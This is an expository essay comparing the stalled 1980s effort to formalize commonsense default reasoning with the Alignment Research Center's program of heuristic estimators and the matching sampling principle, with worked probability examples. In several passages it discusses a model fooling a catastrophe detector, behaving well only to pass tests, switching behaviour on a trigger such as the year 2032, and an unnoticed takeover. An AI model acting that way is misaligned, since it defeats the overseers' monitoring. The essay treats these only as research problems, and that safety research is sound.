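# Why formalizing explanations of computations might succeed where formalizing commonsense inference failed

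## The two projects and the argument that they differ

Defeasible inference means drawing conclusions by default that further information may overturn. People reason this way about nearly everything, and mathematicians do it too when they estimate a quantity they cannot calculate. Two research projects have tried to formalize this kind of reasoning. The first, in artificial intelligence (AI), ran from the 1970s to the 1990s and dealt with common sense, such as what anyone would conclude about birds, boats or loaded guns from a few stated facts. The second began in 2022 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems safe. Its researchers want formal rules for arguments that estimate, without proof, how computations, above all neural networks, behave on average.

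The attempt to formalize commonsense inference stalled, and the case for expecting better from formalizing explanations of computations rests on why it stalled. Both projects try to write exact rules for reasoning that is inexact by nature, so people who know the history of the first will be inclined to expect the second to stall too.

### Common sense in logic

In the stock example of defeasible inference, a person who knows that birds usually fly learns that Tweety is a bird and concludes that Tweety flies. They retract that conclusion when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) counts an inference as defeasible when the reasoner reserves the right to retract the conclusion after learning more.

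Classical logic has no room for such a step. If a sentence follows from a set of facts, it still follows when the set grows, because a proof from the smaller set is also a proof from the larger one. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and the logics that give it up go by the name "nonmonotonic". One might hope to keep classical logic and write the exceptions into the rules. John McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, a paper of 1980, explained why this fails. A rowboat will carry someone across a river if it has oars and rowlocks, if neither is broken, if they fit each other, and so on through a list that anybody can extend. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. (Philosophers had been studying defeasible reasoning since at least the 1950s, but AI researchers rediscovered it in the early 1980s without knowing their work, as John Pollock recounts in *Defeasible Reasoning*.)

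Raymond Reiter's default logic and McCarthy's circumscription, both from 1980, set the pattern. Default logic adds rules of the form "if A, and nothing known contradicts B, conclude B". With such a rule, "Tweety flies" follows from "Tweety is a bird" unless something known rules it out. In the general form, which the University of Groningen's *Reiter's logic for default reasoning* sets out, A is the prerequisite, and the sentences that must not conflict with the known facts (the justifications) may differ from the conclusion. Circumscription is the conjecture that the only things with a given property are those that the known facts force to have it. If the facts name three blocks, circumscription concludes that there are no others, and learning of a fourth cancels that conclusion. For the rowboat, one circumscribes the things that might prevent its use, and concludes that the boat can be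 used if the facts imply no such thing.

McCarthy had large hopes for these tools. Since 1960 he had wanted a program that would store its knowledge as sentences of logic and deduce which actions to perform. One of his test cases was the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, who must cross a river in a two-person boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. He imagined a solver who proposes a bridge upstream, then a helicopter when the questioner forbids bridges, and then a winged horse. The puzzle's wording doesn't exclude any of these, but ordinary people exclude them without being told to, and McCarthy wanted a logic that would do the same. He considered using probabilities but decided against it, because he could not see how the whole situation could have a probability, and because people settle on the normal reading before they even think of a bridge.

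In a 1982 address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Marvin Minsky repeated his view that logic, including nonmonotonic logic, did not suit common sense. His example was that birds can fly, except for ostriches, dead birds and any other exceptions one thinks of. John McCarthy wrote *A Bird Can Fly* (1982) in response to this challenge.

### McDermott's critique

The best-known objection came from one of the project's own contributors, Drew McDermott, who had helped to invent nonmonotonic logic. His "A Critique of Pure Reason" appeared in *Computational Intelligence* in 1987 together with replies. Reichgelt (1987), in a review of the dispute, listed him with McCarthy, Pat Hayes and others as holders of the position that McDermott was now attacking. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, opened by describing the disillusioned Communist who becomes more anti-Communist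 than any born conservative, but granted that McDermott was too reasonable to fit the type.

McDermott criticized logicism, the method of writing down what people know in the language of logic before worrying about the programs that will use it. The method makes sense if most reasoning is deduction, because then the axioms alone determine what a reasoner may conclude, but McDermott held that most reasoning is not deduction. Inferring the cause of an empty soda cup, for example, takes more than deduction. McCarthy accepted this point in his *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) but insisted that deduction was an essential part of the inference. Nonmonotonic logic might have accounted for the rest, but McDermott complained that it was uncomputable. A default rule applies only if nothing known contradicts its conclusion, and, as lecture slides from the University of Maryland,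 Baltimore County point out, no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of sentences is consistent. According to Doyle's *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987), McDermott came to think that the only option was to start programming at once.

This exchange points to four possible reasons why the effort to formalize commonsense inference stalled. McDermott did not list them in this form, and some of the best evidence for them comes from his opponents.

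The project of formalizing commonsense inference lacked an independent standard of correctness. If commonsense reasoning had been deduction, researchers could have tested a set of axioms by checking what followed from it. Default conclusions can't be tested this way, or by checking whether they turn out to be true, because a person can reason well in assuming that a boat is usable and still find that it leaks. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) still describes ensuring that nonmonotonic systems draw the correct inferences as a challenge.

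Without a standard, researchers judged formalisms by their own intuition. A typical paper of the 1980s proposed a formalism, tried it on defaults about things like birds, found a problem and modified the formalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still lists how far a framework does justice to our intuitions among the criteria for judging it. In one famous problem, someone loads a gun and a little later shoots a man called Fred with it. The existing formalisms could not establish that Fred dies, because their rules supported several conflicting sets of conclusions (extensions). McCarthy reported that his group had already produced two new formalisms that solved the problem, and he expected McDermott to come up with others if he worked at it. The right answer about Fred was obvious, but intuition could supply only answers that people would give anyway, and it supplied none for cases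 too complicated for them to have a firm opinion.

The researchers also had no rival method to measure a formalism against. McCarthy counted this in logic's favour, writing that logic was "the only game in town" and that the one real way to beat the logicists was to think of something a lot better. This was a fair challenge, but without a competitor nobody could say whether ten years of nonmonotonic logic amounted to good or poor progress. A competitor eventually came from outside. Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text, do much better on tests of commonsense reasoning than the logical formalisms do, according to *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025).

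That result also bears on the remaining diagnosis, that people had to write the knowledge by hand. This turned out to be harder than learning common sense from data. McCarthy conceded that no one had yet managed to write down what people know separately from how they use it, because no formalism was general enough, and that even toy worlds still posed serious problems. An adequate treatment of commonsense physics alone would take years and "probably require a touch of genius".

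How much these diagnoses explain is disputed. Doyle agreed with most of the critique but thought that the uncomputability came from a bad formulation and disappeared if a default was treated as a preference for making a certain assumption. McCarthy defended the field on the grounds that formal nonmonotonic reasoning was less than ten years old. The word "stalled" also applies only to the original aim, a general logic of common sense. Narrower offshoots, such as answer-set programming (which solves search problems using rules with defaults), were more successful.

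### Heuristic arguments and the presumption of independence

ARC's project starts from a kind of defeasible reasoning with a better record. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) take their first example from number theory, where they estimate how many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, lie below a large number N. A random number in that range is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. The probability that x and x + 2 are both prime is very hard to calculate, so one multiplies the two probabilities as if the events were independent, and expects about N/(ln N)² pairs. One then corrects the estimate. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other effects lower the estimate, and all the known corrections together raise it by about 30 percent. The same reasoning also predicts infinitely many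 pairs of primes x and x + 1. One withdraws that prediction on noticing that one of two neighbouring numbers is always even, just as one withdraws the conclusion that Tweety flies on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Christiano and colleagues themselves call the reasoning "defeasible".

The step that these estimates share is the presumption of independence: treat E[XY], the average of a product, as E[X]E[Y] until someone points out a reason for X and Y to be correlated. The principle is not new, and Christiano and colleagues credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it in essentially this form in 2012. Their contribution is to pose the problem of formalizing it, and they take proof checking as the model. A proof checker takes a statement and a purported proof, and either gives a verdict or stays agnostic. A heuristic estimator takes a quantity X and a set of heuristic arguments π₁,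 …, πₙ, and returns a number,

Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ),

which is the best guess at X in the light of those arguments. It returns a guess even when the set is empty. It takes a set because one proof settles a question, whereas any heuristic argument may have to give way to, or combine with, another. Christiano and colleagues ask that the estimator behave like an expectation (the estimate of a sum must equal the sum of the estimates, for instance), that it respect proofs, and that irrelevant arguments leave its output alone. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six of the properties on their list.

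A circuit with three input bits is enough to show how an estimate and its revision work. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of one another, and let the circuit compute

C = (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₂ AND x₃).

How often does C equal 1? Write A for the first AND gate and B for the second. Each outputs 1 on a quarter of inputs, so E[A] = E[B] = 1/4. For any two events, the probability that at least one happens is

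P(A OR B) = E[A] + E[B] − E[AB].

Without an argument, the presumption of independence gives E[AB] = 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the estimate is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16. Someone then offers an argument π that both gates read the input x₂. Both gates therefore output 1 exactly when all three bits are 1, which has probability 1/8. The covariance of A and B, the amount by which E[AB] exceeds E[A]E[B], is 1/8 − 1/16 = 1/16. Subtracting this from the estimate gives 7/16 − 1/16 = 3/8, which is exact because three of the eight possible inputs (110, 011 and 111) make C equal to 1.

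The default of presuming independence can be off by much more than this. In the circuit that Christiano and colleagues use as an illustration, two correlated gates feed an exclusive-or. Presuming independence at every gate gives 30/64, but the true value is 2/8, a little over half as much.

As in the Tweety example, a new consideration changes a default conclusion. But here the consideration has a definite size, 1/16, which anyone can check by counting through the eight inputs. ARC is interested in circuits whose inputs nobody can count through. A neural network is also a computation, but a vastly larger one, and Christiano and colleagues hope that heuristic arguments could estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in testing.

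### The argument in four premises

Set beside the diagnoses of the earlier stall, the case for ARC's project runs as follows.

1. *Exact target.* The average output of a computation over a stated distribution of inputs is a definite number, so an estimate of it has an error that depends on nobody's opinion.
2. *Baseline.* Random sampling, which runs the computation on random inputs and averages the outputs, estimates the same number, so one can ask whether an estimator does as well for the same computing cost.
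3. *No need for intuition.* The explanations that an estimator uses need not resemble human reasoning, and people need not be able to read them.
4. *Learnable explanations.* A search or a training process can produce the explanations, so nobody has to write them by hand.

*Conclusion.* The obstacles that stopped the formalization of commonsense inference do not apply to formalizing explanations of computations, and the second project might succeed where the first failed.

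This argument is a reconstruction that joins claims from ARC's circle to the older dispute, and no single text sets it out. Christiano and colleagues do not make the comparison. Their survey of related work covers random models of the primes, interactive proofs and theories of logical uncertainty, but not nonmonotonic logic.

They do supply an exact target for testing estimators, P(C), which is the probability that a circuit C outputs 1 on uniformly random input. McCarthy rejected probabilities because people reach the normal reading of a puzzle without ever laying out a space of possibilities, whereas the definition of P(C) fixes that space as all the input strings, equally weighted.

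Sampling has become a more important baseline since 2022. Christiano and colleagues mention it chiefly to show where an estimator could do better. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, and for many circuits an argument based on the circuit's structure needs exponentially less time. The general conjecture that some estimator at least matches sampling, called the matching sampling principle, came later. It is central to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a staff member's personal account of the Alignment Research Center's agenda.

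In 2022, work on heuristic arguments no longer relied on intuition to decide what form an explanation should take, but it still relied on intuition to choose an estimator. Christiano and colleagues class heuristic arguments with formal proofs, as things for a machine to verify, and Jenner (2022) states in *ARC paper* that humans do not have to understand them. Yet the goal was an estimator that accepts as many *intuitively* valid arguments as possible without accepting spurious ones, and Christiano and colleagues admitted that they had no definition of "spurious". They planned to test candidates on a large collection of informal arguments that people find compelling, keeping some back as a private test set. This is uncomfortably close to how researchers had judged default logics. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) looks for a formal requirement instead,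 namely that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

The claim that explanations are learnable has the least support. *A Mike's-Eye View* proposes watching a network during training, recording structure as it enters the weights, and converting that record into advice for the estimator. It also concedes that ARC does not fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type." Mark Xu, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, said in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan that the hardest step was to formalize heuristic arguments in a way that makes them findable. He gave a one-in-seven chance that everything would work out roughly as ARC hoped within about five years.

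Even if all four premises are true, the argument depends on the diagnoses of why the commonsense project stalled being right. If it stalled for some further reason, ARC may face the same problem. The Fred example suggests one candidate. Default rules supported conflicting extensions, and there was no agreed way to choose among them. An estimator must similarly produce one number from arguments that push in opposite directions.

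## Exact expected values as the standard of correctness

The first premise is that a computation's average output is a definite number. *A Mike's-Eye View*, by Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center, uses the example of the fraction of whole numbers below 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. A computer can factor all of the roughly one billion numbers in this range, so people with quite different views about the primes will arrive at the same count.

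The same holds for a neural network. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2022 paper on heuristic arguments and now ARC's executive director, imagines generating mathematics problems at random from a simple distribution and giving them to the language model GPT-5.6. The share that it solves is as definite as the count of prime factors, although nobody can yet predict it by analysing the network. (If the model picks its words partly at random, those random choices count as part of the input.)

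### Exact calculation and approximation

Even when the expected value is a definite number, computing it may be infeasible. A circuit with 100 input bits has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, and nobody knows a general method that is much faster than trying them all. Counting the inputs on which a circuit outputs 1 is #P-hard, so a fast method for it would also let us quickly count the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It would also prove that P = NP, because anyone who can count a problem's solutions can tell whether it has any. Few computer scientists expect such a method to exist.

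To grade an estimator, however, one needs only a good approximation, and random sampling supplies it. For a circuit that outputs 0 or 1, about 40,000 random inputs are enough to come within 0.01 of the true average with a probability of 99.9 percent, however many input bits the circuit has. Suppose that an estimator returns e, that the true average is μ, and that a referee averages the outputs on N fresh random inputs. If the outputs have variance σ², the squared difference between the two answers is, on average,

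(e − μ)² + σ²/N.

The first term is the estimator's true error. The second is noise from the referee's sampling, which the referee can estimate and subtract, or shrink by running more inputs. If the estimator had as much computing time as 1,000 runs take, the referee can use a million runs. The noise is then a thousandth of the squared error of a 1,000-run sample. ARC checks its estimates for small networks against sampling this way.

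### Lifschitz's benchmark problems

Researchers in nonmonotonic logic could not check their answers like this, but they tried to agree on a standard. Vladimir Lifschitz presented a list of benchmark problems at a workshop in 1988 and published it the next year. According to *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems* (Elio and Pelletier, 1993), he drew it up because the field disagreed about which nonmonotonic inferences were correct, and all future formalisms were supposed to conform to it.

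One of Lifschitz's benchmark problems concerns two heavy blocks, X and Y. Heavy blocks are normally on the table, and X is not on the table. The prescribed conclusion is that Y is on the table. Most people would probably agree, but this answer is right only as a matter of judgement. A formalism that drew no conclusion about Y would have made no factual mistake. *The Modal Logic Z Applied to Lifschitz's Benchmark Problems* (1993), a dissertation from the University of Kansas, reports that its logic gives correct solutions, where "correct" means that they agree with Lifschitz's answers.

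Elio and Pelletier studied how far people follow the list. In deductive logic, a person who draws an invalid conclusion is wrong. They thought default reasoning was different, because an artificial agent should reproduce the conclusions people actually draw. On that view, the standard is human behaviour, which varies.

The difficulty has outlasted the early formalisms. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of 28 language models on 20 benchmark problems. One question is whether we can defeasibly infer that Mary isn't an adult, given that adults have driving licences and she has none. GPT-4 answered yes, which was scored as correct, and Mixtral 8x7B answered no. Making this a question of fact would require naming a population and counting how many of its members without a licence are adults, but the problem doesn't specify a population.

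### One question or many

Accuracy is a poor standard for judging an estimate of a single fixed fact. Winer remarks that a smart gambler with limited computing power would put the chance that the trillionth digit of π is even at 50 percent. Let X be 1 if the digit is even and 0 if it is odd. The gambler's estimate of 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4 in either case. A program that always prints 1 does no reasoning, but if the digit happens to be even, its squared error is 0 and it is more accurate than the gambler.

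The program's advantage disappears when we average over many digits. If about half of them are even, its mean squared error is about 1/2, while the gambler's stays at 1/4. We can therefore use accuracy to judge a method of estimation over a family of questions, but not to judge a single estimate.

ARC ran into a practical version of this problem. Its estimators receive an explanation of the network, and if the test consists of a single average, the explanation can simply state the answer. ARC's *Competing with sampling* therefore gives the network M two inputs, a context c and an ordinary input x. The estimator must find the average over x for a context chosen at random, and its score is its squared error averaged over contexts:

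E_c[(estimate(c) − E_x[M(c, x)])²].

If the context is 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ averages to estimate. ARC limits the explanation to about the length of the network's parameter list, which is too short to list every average. A useful explanation therefore has to describe structure that many of the averages share.

The drawback of this repair is that a good average score can include a bad answer to the one question somebody cares about. ARC now accepts that a question that takes n bits to specify may need up to n further bits of advice. Somebody also has to choose the family of questions. The gambler would lose on digits selected for being even, and ARC asks for accuracy only on questions that no adversary has selected. This brings back some judgement, but only about which questions to ask, whereas Lifschitz used judgement to settle the answers.

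### Very rare events

Squared error also works badly for the events that ARC most wants to estimate, those too rare to turn up in testing. Suppose that an event has probability p and that the estimator may use as much computing time as N runs of the network. ARC asks for a squared error no larger than sampling would have, which is p(1 − p)/N. An estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of p². It passes whenever

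p² ≤ p(1 − p)/N, or equivalently N ≤ (1 − p)/p.

For a one-in-a-million event, then, "zero" is an acceptable answer at any budget up to about a million runs.

In an example from ARC, a program labels a model's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each of which has a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this, whereas someone who knew the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million runs. But if the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. At a budget of 1,000 runs, an estimator that returns 10⁻¹⁸ passes in both cases, and so does one that returns zero, so the score doesn't penalize a mistake about whether the conditions are correlated.

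ARC's requirement covers every budget, so the estimator that always returns zero eventually fails, but for an event this rare it fails only at budgets too large to be practical. A better remedy is to measure relative error, the error divided by the true value. An answer of zero is then off by 100 percent however rare the event. Relative error also suits ARC's plan to search for inputs on which a model is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Finding an input that raises the probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻¹² is progress in such a search, but the difference between those values is negligible in squared error.

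Estimates are much harder to check by sampling when accuracy is measured by relative error. For an event with a small probability p, N samples give a typical relative error of about 1/√(pN), so checking an answer to within 10 percent takes about 100/p runs, or 10²⁰ in ARC's example. We also can't expect an estimator to achieve a small relative error on every circuit, because it would have to distinguish a probability of zero from a tiny positive one. That amounts to deciding whether any input makes the circuit output 1, which is NP-hard. Researchers can still test estimators on moderately rare events, or on circuits built so that the answer is known, but they can't check estimates for the rarest events in a real network, even though the true values exist.

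### Defining a catastrophe

ARC's work is motivated by the question of how often an AI system in use will do something catastrophic. This question lacks both a formal definition of "catastrophic" and an explicit distribution of inputs.

In place of the definition, ARC uses a catastrophe detector, a program that reads a model's output and returns 1 if it classifies the output as catastrophic and 0 if not. One might build it from several copies of GPT-5 that deliberate over whether the model is doing anything suspicious. The detector is a computation, so the probability that it returns 1 on a stated distribution is a definite number. The detector defines the number to be estimated even if it is far too slow to check every action of a system in use. ARC concedes that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it.

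One commenter on Christiano's post objected that terms like "catastrophe detector" hide the real problem. Whether an action serves people's purposes depends on who asked for it, what they meant and whom else it affects, and the formal work begins only after someone has reduced all this to an abstraction. In reply to other questions, Christiano suggested using an estimator to estimate the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. That probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over. He granted that this test would miss a takeover that investigators would never notice, and that dealing with this problem will take philosophical work. Winer considers the search for a mathematical standard of good behaviour the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

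The commenter is right that an exact answer about a detector is not an exact answer about catastrophes. The first premise still holds in a narrower form. Once people have chosen a detector, they can grade estimates of how often it fires without further judgement. This helps in building estimators, but it gives ARC no advantage over McCarthy's generation in saying what people mean by a word.

### Empirical regularities

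One could train a generative model to produce realistic inputs from random numbers and treat its output as the missing input distribution. This would make the whole question formal, but an explanation of the combined system would have to account for everything the generator learned from real data.

ARC has publicized posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, on obstacles in its agenda. He feared this problem more than any other. If someone types "Barack" into GPT-2, an early language model, it continues with "Obama". The full reason lies in American political history, but the network contains only the fact that "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in its training data. Matolcsi called this an empirical regularity, something that an explanation of the network can't and shouldn't explain further.

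If an explanation may leave some facts unexplained, we have to specify which ones. A model's tendency to behave nicely whenever a prompt asks it to is also a regularity, and it might hold throughout testing. An explanation that took this regularity as given would miss a model that behaves well in order to pass the tests, which is the case ARC hopes to catch. Matolcsi knew of no principled way to decide which facts can go unexplained.

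Many facts fall in between. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning any theory that connects them. An explanation that derived both from gravity would seem better, but a search for it might use all its resources on physics that the model never learned. Tools raise another difficulty, since a model that solves problems by running Python code succeeds partly because the Python interpreter works, which is a fact about the world outside its weights. ARC's answer at the time was that the explanation should contain as much information about such things as the model does. Matolcsi could not see how this would explain why the model succeeds, rather than why it believes it will.

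In 2025 ARC still expected to treat some logical facts as unexplainable, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. It had dropped this idea by the time it commented on Matolcsi's post in 2026. It now holds that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation. Given a chess program and a particular opponent, an estimator should predict how much losing the queen lowers the program's chance of winning more accurately than playing out games would. On this view, empirical regularities arise only where data come from an unknown distribution. Christiano's post draws the same distinction, between "learning about the environment" and "testing computational machinery".

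To handle the environment, ARC proposes to learn facts about the data, take them as given, and derive the network's behaviour from them mechanistically. It sees no need for a sharp line between facts about the data and facts about the model, because it prefers simpler facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of the model's parameters, while the claim that this particular model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself. That claim could be a fact about the data only if the source drew inputs at random and threw away those on which the model would misbehave, and no sensible learning method would settle on that hypothesis. Facts about tools, such as a calculator's accuracy, count as facts about the environment, to be learned by prediction.

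In principle, this answers the worry about where to draw the line well. It answers the question of what to learn less completely. ARC wants to model roughly the same facts about the data that the AI did, and it admits that choosing them still raises a problem of allocating capacity. ARC has not tested the proposal and intends to do so only after it can explain networks in purely computational settings. Under the new position, if ARC can't explain how a network performs a formally defined task, it can no longer attribute the failure to an empirical regularity.

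### Estimating from real data

Winer describes how learning about the data might work in practice. No analysis of a network's weights will tell anyone how often people ask a chatbot for homework help and how often for relationship advice, so one has to look at samples. ARC otherwise refuses to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, but Winer sees no conflict. Training has optimized a model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimized nature in that way. (This reassurance is weaker where other AI systems write much of the input.)

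In Winer's simplest case, the inputs are Gaussian with a known variance and an unknown mean, and one has T samples. One can run the samples through the function f and average the outputs, or use them to estimate the mean and then calculate the average of f over the resulting Gaussian. The squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/T either way, but the second method has a smaller constant. For example, if f(x) = x² and the variance and true mean are both 1, averaging the outputs gives a mean squared error of 6/T, while estimating the mean first gives about 4/T. The second method is more accurate because it uses the known shape of the distribution and needs the samples only to estimate the mean.

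Winer expects similar gains in far more complicated cases if ARC's general conjecture about matching sampling is true, though he says ARC has spent very little time on them. The gain depends on having the right family of distributions. If the inputs are not Gaussian, the calculation may converge to a wrong answer that more samples won't correct. Checking the answer is also harder with real inputs, because a referee can draw as many fresh inputs as needed from a written-down distribution but has only a limited supply of real ones, and none yet of those a model will receive after its release.

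## Random sampling as the baseline to match

Random sampling can be used to check an estimator's answers, but it is also a competing method of estimation. McCarthy's generation had no such method to compare its work with. The Alignment Research Center admits that it also had no benchmark for deciding whether its estimates were good enough until it adopted sampling as a baseline in 2025. The second premise is that sampling provides this benchmark.

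### What sampling achieves

Suppose that a network's output has mean μ and variance σ² over random inputs. Someone runs the network on N independent inputs and averages the outputs. The sum of N independent outputs has variance Nσ², and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. The average is neither too high nor too low in expectation, so this variance is also its mean squared error. ARC writes the number of runs as 1/ε², where ε is a tolerance that one can set as small as one likes. The baseline is then

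mean squared error = σ²/N = ε²σ²,

at the cost of 1/ε² runs. With ε = 0.01, for example, 10,000 runs bring the squared error down to a ten-thousandth of the variance. Halving the typical error always takes four times as many runs, whatever the network computes.

Random sampling is hard to improve on for someone who knows nothing about the function. *On the optimality of the Monte-Carlo estimator* (2019) proves that independent points give the smallest worst-case mean squared error of any way of drawing N random points and averaging the function's values there. This holds when no single input has a positive probability. A construction from 1986 spreads points over a sphere in a coordinated way, and its worst-case error is about four times that of independent points.

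Knowing the function's structure can reduce the number of runs needed. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent one-in-a-million conditions. Sampling the catastrophe directly takes about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million, because the runs for each condition add up instead of multiplying. (A million runs per condition gives only a rough estimate. Getting each probability to within about 10 percent takes 100 million runs per condition.) Understanding the program establishes the independence, but the three probabilities still come from sampling, and ARC wants an estimator that doesn't sample at all.

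### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that such an estimator can always do at least as well as sampling. Write M for a network's architecture and θ for its parameters, so that M_θ turns a string of n bits into a number. ARC's first version of the matching sampling principle runs as follows. For every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant multiple of θ in length, such that for every tolerance ε:

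1. G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of M_θ;
2. the squared error of G is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output;
3. G is mechanistic.

The order of the clauses means that a single estimator has to serve every setting of the parameters. Only the explanation may be tailored to the parameters, and the same explanation has to work at every budget. ARC limits the explanation's length partly on philosophical grounds, arguing that it would be an "outrageous coincidence" for an object to have much more structure than its size.

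This version fails because π can simply contain the average, which G then copies out. ARC's repair, the random context c, changes the second condition to

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

The right side is the error that sampling 1/ε² inputs for each context would give. The explanation may depend on θ but not on c. ARC can't require accuracy on every context, because c might encode a program and x the program's input. G would then have to estimate the average output of an arbitrary program without advice about it.

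The repair leaves a gap. If a network ignores its context, all the averages are equal and one number in π is again enough. Besides, random sampling itself satisfies the first two conditions with no explanation at all, since its expected squared error is exactly the right-hand side. Without the third condition the conjecture would be trivially true, so its content depends heavily on the word "mechanistic". (Another variant requires that a process running alongside training be able to find π.)

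### What "mechanistic" rules out

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but Jacob Hilton explained its working meaning in the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) by contrasting it with sampling. People who sample see a large output on one input and assume that whatever made it large is also at work on other inputs, without finding out what that was. A mechanistic estimator may generalize from one input to another only by identifying the reason the output was large.

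In ARC's illustration, the explanation gives an estimate of 0 for the average output and contains nothing else useful. The estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. For n-bit inputs, the mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, because only 100 of the 2ⁿ outputs are known and there is no structural reason to change the estimate for the others. With 100-bit inputs, that is about 10⁻²⁸.

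This looks unreasonable, since almost anyone would bet that the network always returns 1. ARC replies that if it does, there is a short explanation why, and the estimator can answer 1 once given it. The strictness also guards against wrongly assuming that untested inputs are like tested ones. In Hilton's example, a model behaves well until it works out from its input that the year is 2032, so tests on ordinary documents show only good behaviour.

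Winer extends the Alignment Research Center's ban to the parts of a network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, one may not assume that they are correlated in general. One also may not build a very complicated object from the network, sample that object's behaviour, and treat the sample as typical.

A mechanistic estimator can still choose inputs at random, as Winer shows by estimating the average of the Liouville function λ over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰. λ is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. Suppose someone picks 1,000 of these numbers at random, factors them, and finds that 530 have an even number of prime factors and 470 an odd number. Their λ values add up to 60, so sampling gives an estimate of 60/1,000, or 0.06. Winer's mechanistic estimator starts from the presumptions that λ is +1 half the time and that its values at different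 numbers are uncorrelated. Its initial estimate is therefore 0, and each factored number corrects only its own share of the total. The final estimate is the same sum divided by 2³⁰ instead of 1,000, or about 0.00000006.

If λ behaves like a series of coin tosses, the mechanistic answer is far more accurate than sampling. The true average is then typically about 2⁻¹⁵, or 0.00003, in size, so even the initial guess of 0 is off by only about that much. Sampling 1,000 numbers typically gives an error of about 0.03, and it would take about a billion samples to match the guess's accuracy.

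Winer grants that the estimator could perform terribly if the two presumptions were wrong. A nineteenth-century mathematician could have used it without being able to prove either one. Winer noted in June 2026 that the first now had a proof and that the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. ARC's general claim, which doesn't require such proofs, is that whenever a presumption of this kind is false, some heuristic argument shows how, and the estimator can be given that argument as advice.

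### Why a mechanistic estimator might keep up

ARC supports the principle with the example of a circuit that has 100 input bits and outputs 0 or 1. A naive heuristic argument gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 random inputs are enough to detect the difference. Chance can't produce a one-percentage-point gap over all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, so something about the circuit must cause it.

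Perhaps different gates share inputs, so their outputs are correlated. The explanation can then describe the correlation, and the estimator can correct its answer without running the circuit.

Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output. There are then only 1,024 distinct cases, and a shortfall of one percentage point could easily be chance, since the typical deviation in 1,024 coin tosses is about 1.6 points. Nothing else explains the shortfall, so the explanation should include only the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant. The estimator can run all 1,024 cases and get the exact answer with about a tenth of the work that sampling needs to detect the shortfall.

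The second case also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. With a budget of 512 runs, the estimator can check half of the cases and assume that the rest split evenly, which gives a mean squared error of 1/8,192 when the outputs are effectively random. Sampling 512 inputs gives 1/2,048, which is four times as large. The estimator's advantage here is greater at other budgets, but ARC expects that there will often be some range of budgets in which the best mechanistic estimate is only slightly better than sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling everywhere will do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure. But an estimator could satisfy the principle while doing no better than sampling on the networks people care about.

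If an estimator does worse than sampling when given an explanation, ARC concludes that the explanation left out some of the structure. Any single failure can therefore be blamed on the explanation rather than the principle. The principle would be empty without its limits on length and running time. The missing structure has to fit into an explanation about as long as θ, and the estimator has to use it in the time that sampling takes.

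The case is harder if someone has searched for unlucky parameters. Suppose each θ produces a completely random function, and an adversary picks the θ whose function has an average furthest from one half. No structure explains the deviation, so ARC lets π include the claim that θ is unlucky in this way and doesn't require G to verify it. If θ is k bits long, the adversary chooses among 2ᵏ functions, and the largest squared deviation among them is roughly k times the usual size. If verification were required, the estimator would need about k times as long to compete with sampling, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible in practice.

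### Better samplers and universal programs

ARC could have chosen a stronger baseline than simple random sampling. Importance sampling, for example, draws the inputs that matter for a rare event more often than they naturally occur, then gives each one less weight. Hilton said that the strongest forms of the conjecture would require a mechanistic estimator to outperform any sampling method, and conceded that ARC had not shown this for realistic language models.

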